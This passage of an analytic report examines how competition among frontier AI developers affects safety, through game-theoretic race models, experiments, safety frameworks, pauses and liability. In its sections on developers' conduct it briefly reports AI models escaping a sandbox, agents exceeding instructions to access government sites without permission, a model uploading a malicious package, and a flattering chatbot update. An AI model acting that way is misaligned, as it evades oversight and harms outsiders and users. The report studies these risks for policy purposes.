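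If teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

winner's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. The second team would do so because winning would be worth almost 0.4 to it, while losing would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

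More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the leader is ahead by an average of 0.33 with two teams, 0.25 with three and 0.17 with five. With enmity set to 1, the average chance of disaster is then 67, 75 and 83 percent, respectively.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about how close the race is can make it more dangerous. Teams cut safety most when the race is close, but they can react only if they know it is close. However, each team in this model chooses its safety level once, so it cannot respond when it sees a rival slow down.

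### A race that every firm would rather avoid

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed because each firm has more rivals to beat.

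When more than a certain number of firms compete, they race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose AGI would earn the winner $10 billion, and a disaster would destroy every firm's existing business, each worth $50 billion. If one firm stays out, its rivals still race and the chance of disaster is 20 percent, so it expects to lose $10 billion. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 22 percent, but it has an even chance of winning if there is no disaster. Its expected payoff is then 0.5 × 0.78 × 10 − 0.22 × 50 = −$7.1 billion, so it joins because it expects to lose less. Even a firm that was sure to beat its rivals would expect 7.8 − 11 = −$3.2 billion, so every firm would be better off if nobody raced.

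When each firm gets more resources, such as computing power, AGI always arrives sooner. The effect on safety depends on the same threshold. The extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because firms spend some of them on safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many.

### How much delay would a racing company accept?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026; not the Gan who studied Texan thrifts) presents a quantitative model of the race. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A company that devotes less reaches the end of the period later, but safety researchers have more time to learn how to make the later,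 more dangerous models safe. If any company loses control of its AI, all the companies lose their value.

Gan calls the reduction in danger from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. It is a reduction in cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of companies, which is 3 in the main case.
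- r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving the same profits a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- κ measures how much the prize for commercial leadership depends on arriving early. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.
- π is the prize as a share of everything the companies will be worth at the end, which Gan sets at one half.

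The formula follows from comparing what one company loses and gains by delaying. Suppose three companies are level and one of them delays by a month. It loses 0.25 percent of its expected value because its profits arrive later. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by one-twentieth, from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. Since the prize makes up half of its expected value, it loses another 2.5 percent. In return, the company reduces only the danger from its own research, which is a third of the total. It therefore delays only if a third of V is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least 8.25 percent.

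A rule that slowed all three companies equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged and reduce the danger from all of them. They would then gain from another month of delay whenever V was above 0.25 percent, a threshold 33 times lower.

| Case | Lowest V at which companies accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
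|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three companies, speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two companies racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The probability is also 81 percent with five companies, because companies already use the maximum of 95 percent of their computing power for capability research when there are four. The remaining 5 percent goes to safety.

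### Where the 75 percent comes from

The figures for three racing companies are inputs to the model. Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to match. The other rows show how the outcome would change from that starting point.

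Gan also calculated a case in which racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule would lower it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Coordination still helps a lot, but how much depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks AI is to begin with.

Racing companies move faster than a common rule would allow because they are in a contest for the prize and because each ignores the harm that its research could do to the others. Each force strengthens the other, so the importance of each depends on which one Gan removes first. If speed stops affecting the prize, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If companies instead start to count all the danger they create, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39 percent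 of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the main case and 44 percent in the 25 percent case.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, companies in this model would use more than half their computing power for capability research even if speed did not affect the prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff. If the risk is that low, the model predicts a fast race, but not because of the prize.

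The results also depend on safety researchers learning quickly. If they learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow development. Gan's estimate of how fast they learn comes from the same worked example, in which independent safety assessments and a government limit on risk reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent.

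The effect of the number of companies is less certain than the table suggests. Gan assumes that adding a company does not increase the total danger if all companies work at the same speed. If each new company instead adds its own danger, companies may do less research as their number grows. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated as the number of companies grows from one to five.

### Does it help if one company slows down?

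In Gan's main case, one company's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule for all three companies would. If one company cuts its capability research to the 0.06 percent that the rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the rule.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, when one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and safely, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

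According to Gan, publishing research could slow the race as much as a common rule would. If every company released its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added to the shared technology. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### When shared danger makes rivals hold back

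In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

Suppose each year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as a firm can. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster (half of 20 − 10). A firm that races while its rival keeps pace gains 10 points (half of 20). If the risk of disaster is the same whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on how that risk compares with these two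 gains:

| Yearly risk of disaster when ahead of safety | What firms do if they start level with safety |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race, because even racing together pays |
| 5% to 10% | Race if they expect the other to race, keep pace if they expect it to keep pace |
| Above 10% | Keep pace, because racing forever no longer pays even against a rival that races |

Greater danger can therefore make firms more careful, even without a regulator or an agreement. In the middle range, both firms would prefer to keep pace, but neither can make that happen alone if the other is determined to race. If the technology is already far ahead of safety when the game begins, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

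Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose each firm sees its rival's new models only when they go on sale, six months after development. A firm could race in secret during that time and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacted. When the danger is in the middle range, firms can keep pace only if this delay is short enough. When the danger is high, they can keep pace however long the delay, but they can also end up racing if each expects the other to race.

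*Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models a different situation, in which danger comes only from advancing the technology and a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop eventually, though they may go further than a monopolist would. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may continue forever, and disaster is then certain.

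A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. When such distrust is strong, neither firm ever stops. When trust is moderate, faster detection can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, even though both might have stopped at once if detection were slower.

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down too, whereas a team in Armstrong and colleagues' model that learns the race is close can respond only by cutting safety. This difference explains why these results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. Whether transparency helps therefore depends on whether developers can change course in time.

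Similar reasoning may apply to governments. RAND modelled international competition for AGI as a trade-off between the advantage of being first and risks such as loss of control or war. It concluded that incentives are likely to keep favouring acceleration.

### Releasing too early or waiting too long

A developer also decides when to release a finished system, and Choi and colleagues found that competition can lead firms to release too early or too late. In their model, two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. Each can release it now or test it first, and a firm that releases first keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

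Suppose the product has a 70 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it would earn $100 million in each of two periods. If it is unsafe, the firm must pay $300 million in damages and withdraw it. The two firms use such similar technology that their products are either both safe or both unsafe. A test that takes one period would show for certain which is the case. Releasing now would lose an expected $20 million in the first period (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20), so the firms would earn the most in total if both tested first.

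But if one firm releases early and keeps 80 percent of the market instead of half, it gains 0.3 × 100 × 0.7 = $21 million in the second period. That outweighs the $20 million loss, so both firms release untested products. If the early firm would keep only 70 percent, the gain is $14 million, and a firm does better by waiting if its rival waits. But if the rival releases early, a firm that also releases early shares the first-period market and its losses. Releasing early then costs it only $10 million, so it does better by releasing too. Choi and colleagues call the 70 percent case a race driven by the fear of missing out.

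Firms are more likely to race when their technologies are similar. If one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the firm is more likely to face competition later and has more to gain from being first.

Firms may instead wait too long when tests are unreliable and only real use reveals whether a product is safe. Each firm then wants the other to release first and take the risk. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long as the probability that the technology is unsafe rises. When the technology is very dangerous, no firm releases it in the first period, which is also what they would choose if they decided together.

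### People and language models in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 340 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

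The researchers found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, though they had predicted safer play at 90 percent. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The rules may explain the first result. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie, and each ends with 59 points. If one player instead chooses Unsafe once, that player has a 10 percent chance of losing everything at the highest risk level but otherwise wins the whole prize, for an expected score of about 99 points. At the 60 percent level, the expected score is about 103, so the incentive to choose Unsafe once was almost the same in both groups.

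Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds were about 80 percent higher. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but this difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experiment had no comparison group of players without a rival, so it cannot show that competition caused the risk-taking.

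Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five, and neither became steadily less safe as the group grew.

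These results are weak evidence of how AI companies behave. Telling a model that it was playing a cautious or a daring executive changed its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Models may also misunderstand the game. When the researchers questioned one small model, it recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time.

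### Do the models' assumptions fit AI companies?

Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al. both assume that a safer developer is a slower one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lends this some support, noting that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. But if Rinehart is right that alignment work also makes products more useful, a racing company would do some of it anyway. The trade-off between safety and speed is probably strongest for work whose benefits customers wouldn't notice, such as testing whether a model would resist being shut down.

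Safety spending plays a smaller part in the other models of development. Fudenberg and Koh's firms cannot speed up safety research, and Gan's companies each devote a fixed 5 percent of their computing power to it. When Gan raised that share to 25 percent, companies responded by spending more on capability research too. The probability of catastrophe still fell from 75 to 54 percent, so a rule requiring more safety spending could help even if it did not stop the race.

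Another common assumption, that a disaster would ruin every developer, may hold for a loss of control over very advanced AI but not for a smaller accident. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm with an unsafe product leaves the market and a rival with a safe one takes its customers. A firm would then have less to fear from a rival's recklessness, and that fear is what makes restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's models. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

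In most of these models, customers reward speed or capability but not safety. Gan's model leaves out income from customers during the takeoff period, and the prize depends only on when each company arrives. If buyers preferred safer systems, some safety work would help a company win, as it does in Tsoy's model. But a business that can tell whether an AI system deletes its files has no way to judge whether the developer's next model will escape control.

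## What have AI developers done under competitive pressure?

AI developers have weakened some of their safety commitments and cited competition as a reason. They have also delayed models and stopped training runs while rivals carried on. Most of these actions are well documented, but the evidence about motives comes largely from the companies and from people who have left them.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

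Most leading developers have a safety framework, a voluntary policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards each one requires. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published one. At least six of them compared their own risk with that of competitors, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London.

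The comparison uses marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, refusing that help may protect nobody, but the safeguard still takes the company time and money.

| Company | Comparison in its 2025 policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
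| OpenAI | Could adjust safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
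| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, it may lower a safeguard only after confirming that the rival's system exists and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but removed that line in September.

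In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. It announced in August that it would revise the document.

### How matching a rival can raise total risk

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can tell when such a clause applies. A developer has limited information about a rival's model and may not see all of its safeguards. The developer also has a commercial reason to judge those safeguards weak.

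Lowering safeguards to a rival's level increases total risk except in special cases, even when the developer has perfect information. The risk of deliberate misuse stays the same only if the attacker knows about the rival's weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. Accidents depend on the number of users, so a second chatbot that gives dangerous health advice harms people who never used the first. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent.

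Small increases also accumulate. Suppose every developer treats a 5 percent rise in total risk as too small to matter. After twenty releases that each raise the risk by 5 percent, it is 2.65 times its original level (1.05²⁰), although no single release exceeded 5 percent. Developers would see this cumulative rise if they compared the newest model with the technology of 2023, but not if they compared it with the latest rival model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which of these baselines they use.

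OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it would cut its own safeguards, but if the rival cuts again, OpenAI may too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned of a similar problem before most of these clauses existed. It said that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

A forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, argues that the marginal-risk excuse is weak anyway in an industry with only three to ten frontier developers, since each should account for at least a tenth of the danger. A reply disputes the arithmetic. If three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2 percent, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96 percent. The reply's numbers are right, but judging developers by marginal risk is dangerous because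 each of the three can claim to add just 3.2 percentage points, and that claim becomes more persuasive as the overall danger grows.

### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

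Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. It now promises weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in place, and it promised a significant effort to match any rival whose safeguards are more effective, provided the cost is comparable.

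Anthropic gave competition as part of its reason for the change. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, but adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

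This is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of its rivals, but a company's explanation doesn't prove what caused its decision, since blaming competitors sounds better than saying the safeguards were too expensive. Anthropic also had another reason for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it.

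Opinions of the change differ. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without also adopting the new public risk reports.

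### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days, citing people familiar with the testing. One of them said that testers had been able to spend six months on GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. In a framework published that month, OpenAI called for tests that could keep up with rapid development, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

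Less testing time does not necessarily mean less safety. US airlines ran their engines for longer between overhauls after deregulation, and Kennet found no increase in engine failures. But OpenAI reported in July 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, that its pre-deployment tests had missed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, and that it had suspended internal access to the model after seeing them. Running the same tests for longer might not have caught them either.

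Developers have sometimes published safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental, though people were already using it.

Developers are also releasing models quickly. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By September 28, OpenAI had launched Astra and was deciding whether to release its successor. The short gap between models could mean that safety work was rushed, or that AI now does much of the engineering.

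One widely reported sign of haste is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### OpenAI's pauses

Competition does not always outweigh caution. OpenAI stopped twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 while its rivals kept going.

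OpenAI announced the first pause on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The reasons were early evidence of how capable Astra might be at hacking and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

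OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and it reported that the precautions caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI's second pause, of training and evaluation, ran from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It followed the company's disclosure that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. On September 28, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the danger of unauthorised behaviour. The same day, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document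 the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

These decisions are good evidence against a simple race to the bottom, since OpenAI gave up time that its rivals could use. They are weaker evidence that developers will hold back when the danger is to outsiders, because each pause followed an incident that had already embarrassed OpenAI or could have exposed it to legal trouble. A company with no concern for outsiders might also have paused to repair its systems.

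The August pause also did not make OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, stop. Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly. A two-week pause is a poor test of that prediction because it commits the firm to very little. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a pause with other developers (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Such coordination raises antitrust questions.

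### Competing on safety

Some people in the industry expect competition to improve safety. Anthropic has popularised the idea of a "race to the top", in which a developer shows that a safe product can sell and its rivals have to follow. Williams and colleagues describe how a good safety record may earn a company a "trust premium" by attracting customers, business partners and skilled staff, and by protecting its reputation if something goes wrong.

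Customers can force a developer to fix a fault quickly. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and praise bad ideas. Altman promised fixes, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company had a strong commercial reason to act, because dissatisfied users could see the fault and easily switch to another chatbot.

Critics on the forum LessWrong reply that this pressure works only for faults that customers notice, which excludes most harm to outsiders. Competition can also leave some developers far behind others in publishing safety frameworks. Meta published its first in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic.

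Governments were pushing for these frameworks, so their spread, sometimes cited as evidence of a race to the top, may not be due to competition alone. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That study assessed them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found little independent oversight. A company can therefore gain some reputation for safety by publishing a framework, while customers have few ways to check whether the company follows it.

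In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but they also proposed shared safety standards.

### What departing staff have said

Several employees issued public warnings when they left the leading developers in 2026. *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

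David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Staff who resign in protest have seen decisions that outsiders cannot, and Robinson's job gave unusually direct knowledge of how OpenAI assessed its models. But these staff are not representative, and satisfied staff rarely speak publicly. The people who answer for the companies have an interest in defending them. A company's culture could also break down for reasons other than competition, as Boeing's apparently did, so even accurate testimony about poor safety would not show that competition was the cause.

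### What it would take to measure the effect

Economists could study competition among banks because thousands of banks faced different amounts of it. Banks in states that had not yet opened their borders to out-of-state banks served as a comparison. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and they all compete with one another, so none is in a protected market that could serve the same purpose.

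AI also has no agreed accident rate comparable to airlines' accidents per million departures, because developers share no definition of a serious incident and no measure of use to divide by. OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 may mean that its models misbehaved more than other companies' did, or that it looked harder and published more. AI companies could also respond to criticism by reporting less, just as pilots reported fewer near collisions once the government could punish them.

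Even a perfect count of incidents might not help much. If five developers each had two serious incidents a year, chance alone would often move the total of ten up or down by three, enough to hide a 20 percent increase due to competition.

Records of safety work would be more useful, because every release produces some. Developers could report how many days and staff hours they spent on each test, when outside evaluators received the model, which problems remained at release, and whether managers overruled a request for more time. Researchers could then study what happens when a rival releases a strong model unexpectedly. Suppose a surprise release in coding leads other developers to cut the testing of their own coding models from 60 days to 30, while testing of their image models falls from 60 to 50. The difference-in-differences estimate is

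(30 − 60) − (50 − 60) = −20 days

Competition would then have shortened testing by 20 days, if the two kinds of model would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers would still need to find out whether the shorter testing made the models more dangerous. To do so, an independent team could run the same tests on every model at release, then repeat them later with better methods to find what the developer had missed.

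OpenAI has begun to let outsiders collect some of this information. It announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in November 2026, that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their findings could show whether OpenAI's safety work is adequate. Showing how competition affects that work would require comparable records from OpenAI's rivals, preferably starting before the next surprise release.

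## Which mechanisms carry over to frontier AI developers?

The owners of a leading AI developer would lose a great deal in a disaster, which should make them careful, just as a valuable charter makes bankers careful. But a rival's disaster could ruin a careful company too, the worst harm would fall mostly on outsiders, and customers cannot see the dangers that worry researchers most. Nobody can yet directly measure how competition affects AI safety, so evidence from other industries is useful only to the extent that their conditions resemble those of AI.

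### What a developer would lose

Charter value restrains a bank if its future profits are large and its owners expect to lose them when a gamble fails. Investors expect large profits from Anthropic. The company first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. They opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which still valued it at more than $1.7 trillion.

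Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was only $16.3 billion, so most of that value is expected future profit. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that this was mainly an accounting effect, because the company had to revalue notes it had issued to investors as its own value rose. Its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

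For a company worth $1.7 trillion, each percentage point of risk that a disaster will destroy it costs shareholders $17 billion on average. A $1 billion safety project would pay for itself if it reduced that risk by 0.06 percentage points. By comparison, an airline's shareholders lost about $31 million after a crash caused by pilot error.

This reasoning applies only to disasters that would destroy the company. Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that a severe incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Smaller incidents have not done such damage. Investors still bought the shares after one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public library of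 Python software, an incident described in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

A government can also close a bank by revoking its charter, and *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that the US government could shut Anthropic down. But that threat encourages caution only if officials use it against reckless companies. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had refused to allow some lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government was therefore penalising a developer for limiting how people could use its models, not for taking risks.

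### When a rival's disaster ruins everyone

Charter value is a weaker restraint when a careful company can lose its future profits through someone else's mistake. In the earlier example, a bank that paid depositors 3 percent stayed prudent because gambling would gain it 5.8 in the current period but cost it 9.5 in expected future profits. Suppose there is now also a chance q in each period that a rival's disaster destroys this bank's future profits, however careful it has been. Its charter is then worth

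V = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.95(1 − q))

and gambling costs it 0.1 × 0.95(1 − q)V in expected future profits.

| Chance of a rival's disaster (q) | Charter value | Gain from gambling | Expected loss from gambling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 5.8 | 9.5 | Prudent |
| 1% | 84 | 5.8 | 7.9 | Prudent |
| 3.1% | 63 | 5.8 | 5.8 | Indifferent |
| 5% | 51 | 5.8 | 4.6 | Gamble |
| 10% | 34 | 5.8 | 2.9 | Gamble |

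The gain from gambling stays the same, but the bank has less to lose because its profits may disappear anyway. One rival taking the same gamble would raise q to 10 percent, well above the threshold. Two such banks might therefore both be prudent or both gamble, depending on what each expects the other to do.

For AI, this applies to catastrophes but not to modest accidents, after which customers would probably switch to other developers. If one company lost control of a powerful system, or its model helped someone start a pandemic, the damage could ruin every developer directly or lead governments to shut down the industry.

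The example assumes the bank cannot affect q. If the bank's caution led a rival to be more careful too, as in some of Fudenberg and Koh's results, it would also lower q and so be worth more. The 3.1 percent threshold depends on invented profits and odds, so it shows the direction of the effect but is not an estimate for AI.

A developer may also lose its future profits by being too slow. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. Suppose that rivals in the bank example never cause a disaster but may overtake a prudent bank and take its future profits, while a bank that gambles is fast enough to avoid this. The bank then starts to gamble once the chance of being overtaken reaches about 1.8 percent per period. This is lower than the 3.1 percent threshold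 for a rival's disaster because gambling protects the bank from being overtaken but not from a rival's disaster. A high valuation can therefore give a developer reason to hurry as well as to take care.

### Who would pay for the largest harms?

Limited liability weakens the incentive for caution when a company could cause more harm than its owners can lose. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its S-1, according to Mowshowitz. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the share sale raised another $81.3 billion. Even if the company received all of that money, it would have about $212 billion. The table compares this sum and the company's market value of about $1.7 trillion with disasters of different sizes. It values each life at $4 million, the figure Savage used for airline passengers.

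| Deaths | Harm | Share that the company's cash could cover | Share that its owners could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $400 billion | 53% | All |
| 1 million | $4 trillion | 5% | 43% |
| 10 million | $40 trillion | 0.5% | 4% |

The last two columns differ because most of the company's market value is expected profit, which a disaster would destroy before victims could claim it. A disaster that killed 100,000 people might cost the owners more than the harm itself, so limited liability would hardly affect their incentives. If it killed 10 million, they would bear almost none of the harm. Askell and colleagues also noted in 2019 that a company might give too little weight to catastrophes that cost more than it could pay.

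Even the owners' losses in the table depend on someone being able to connect the harm to the company. Askell and colleagues doubt that courts could hold any one developer responsible for diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online.

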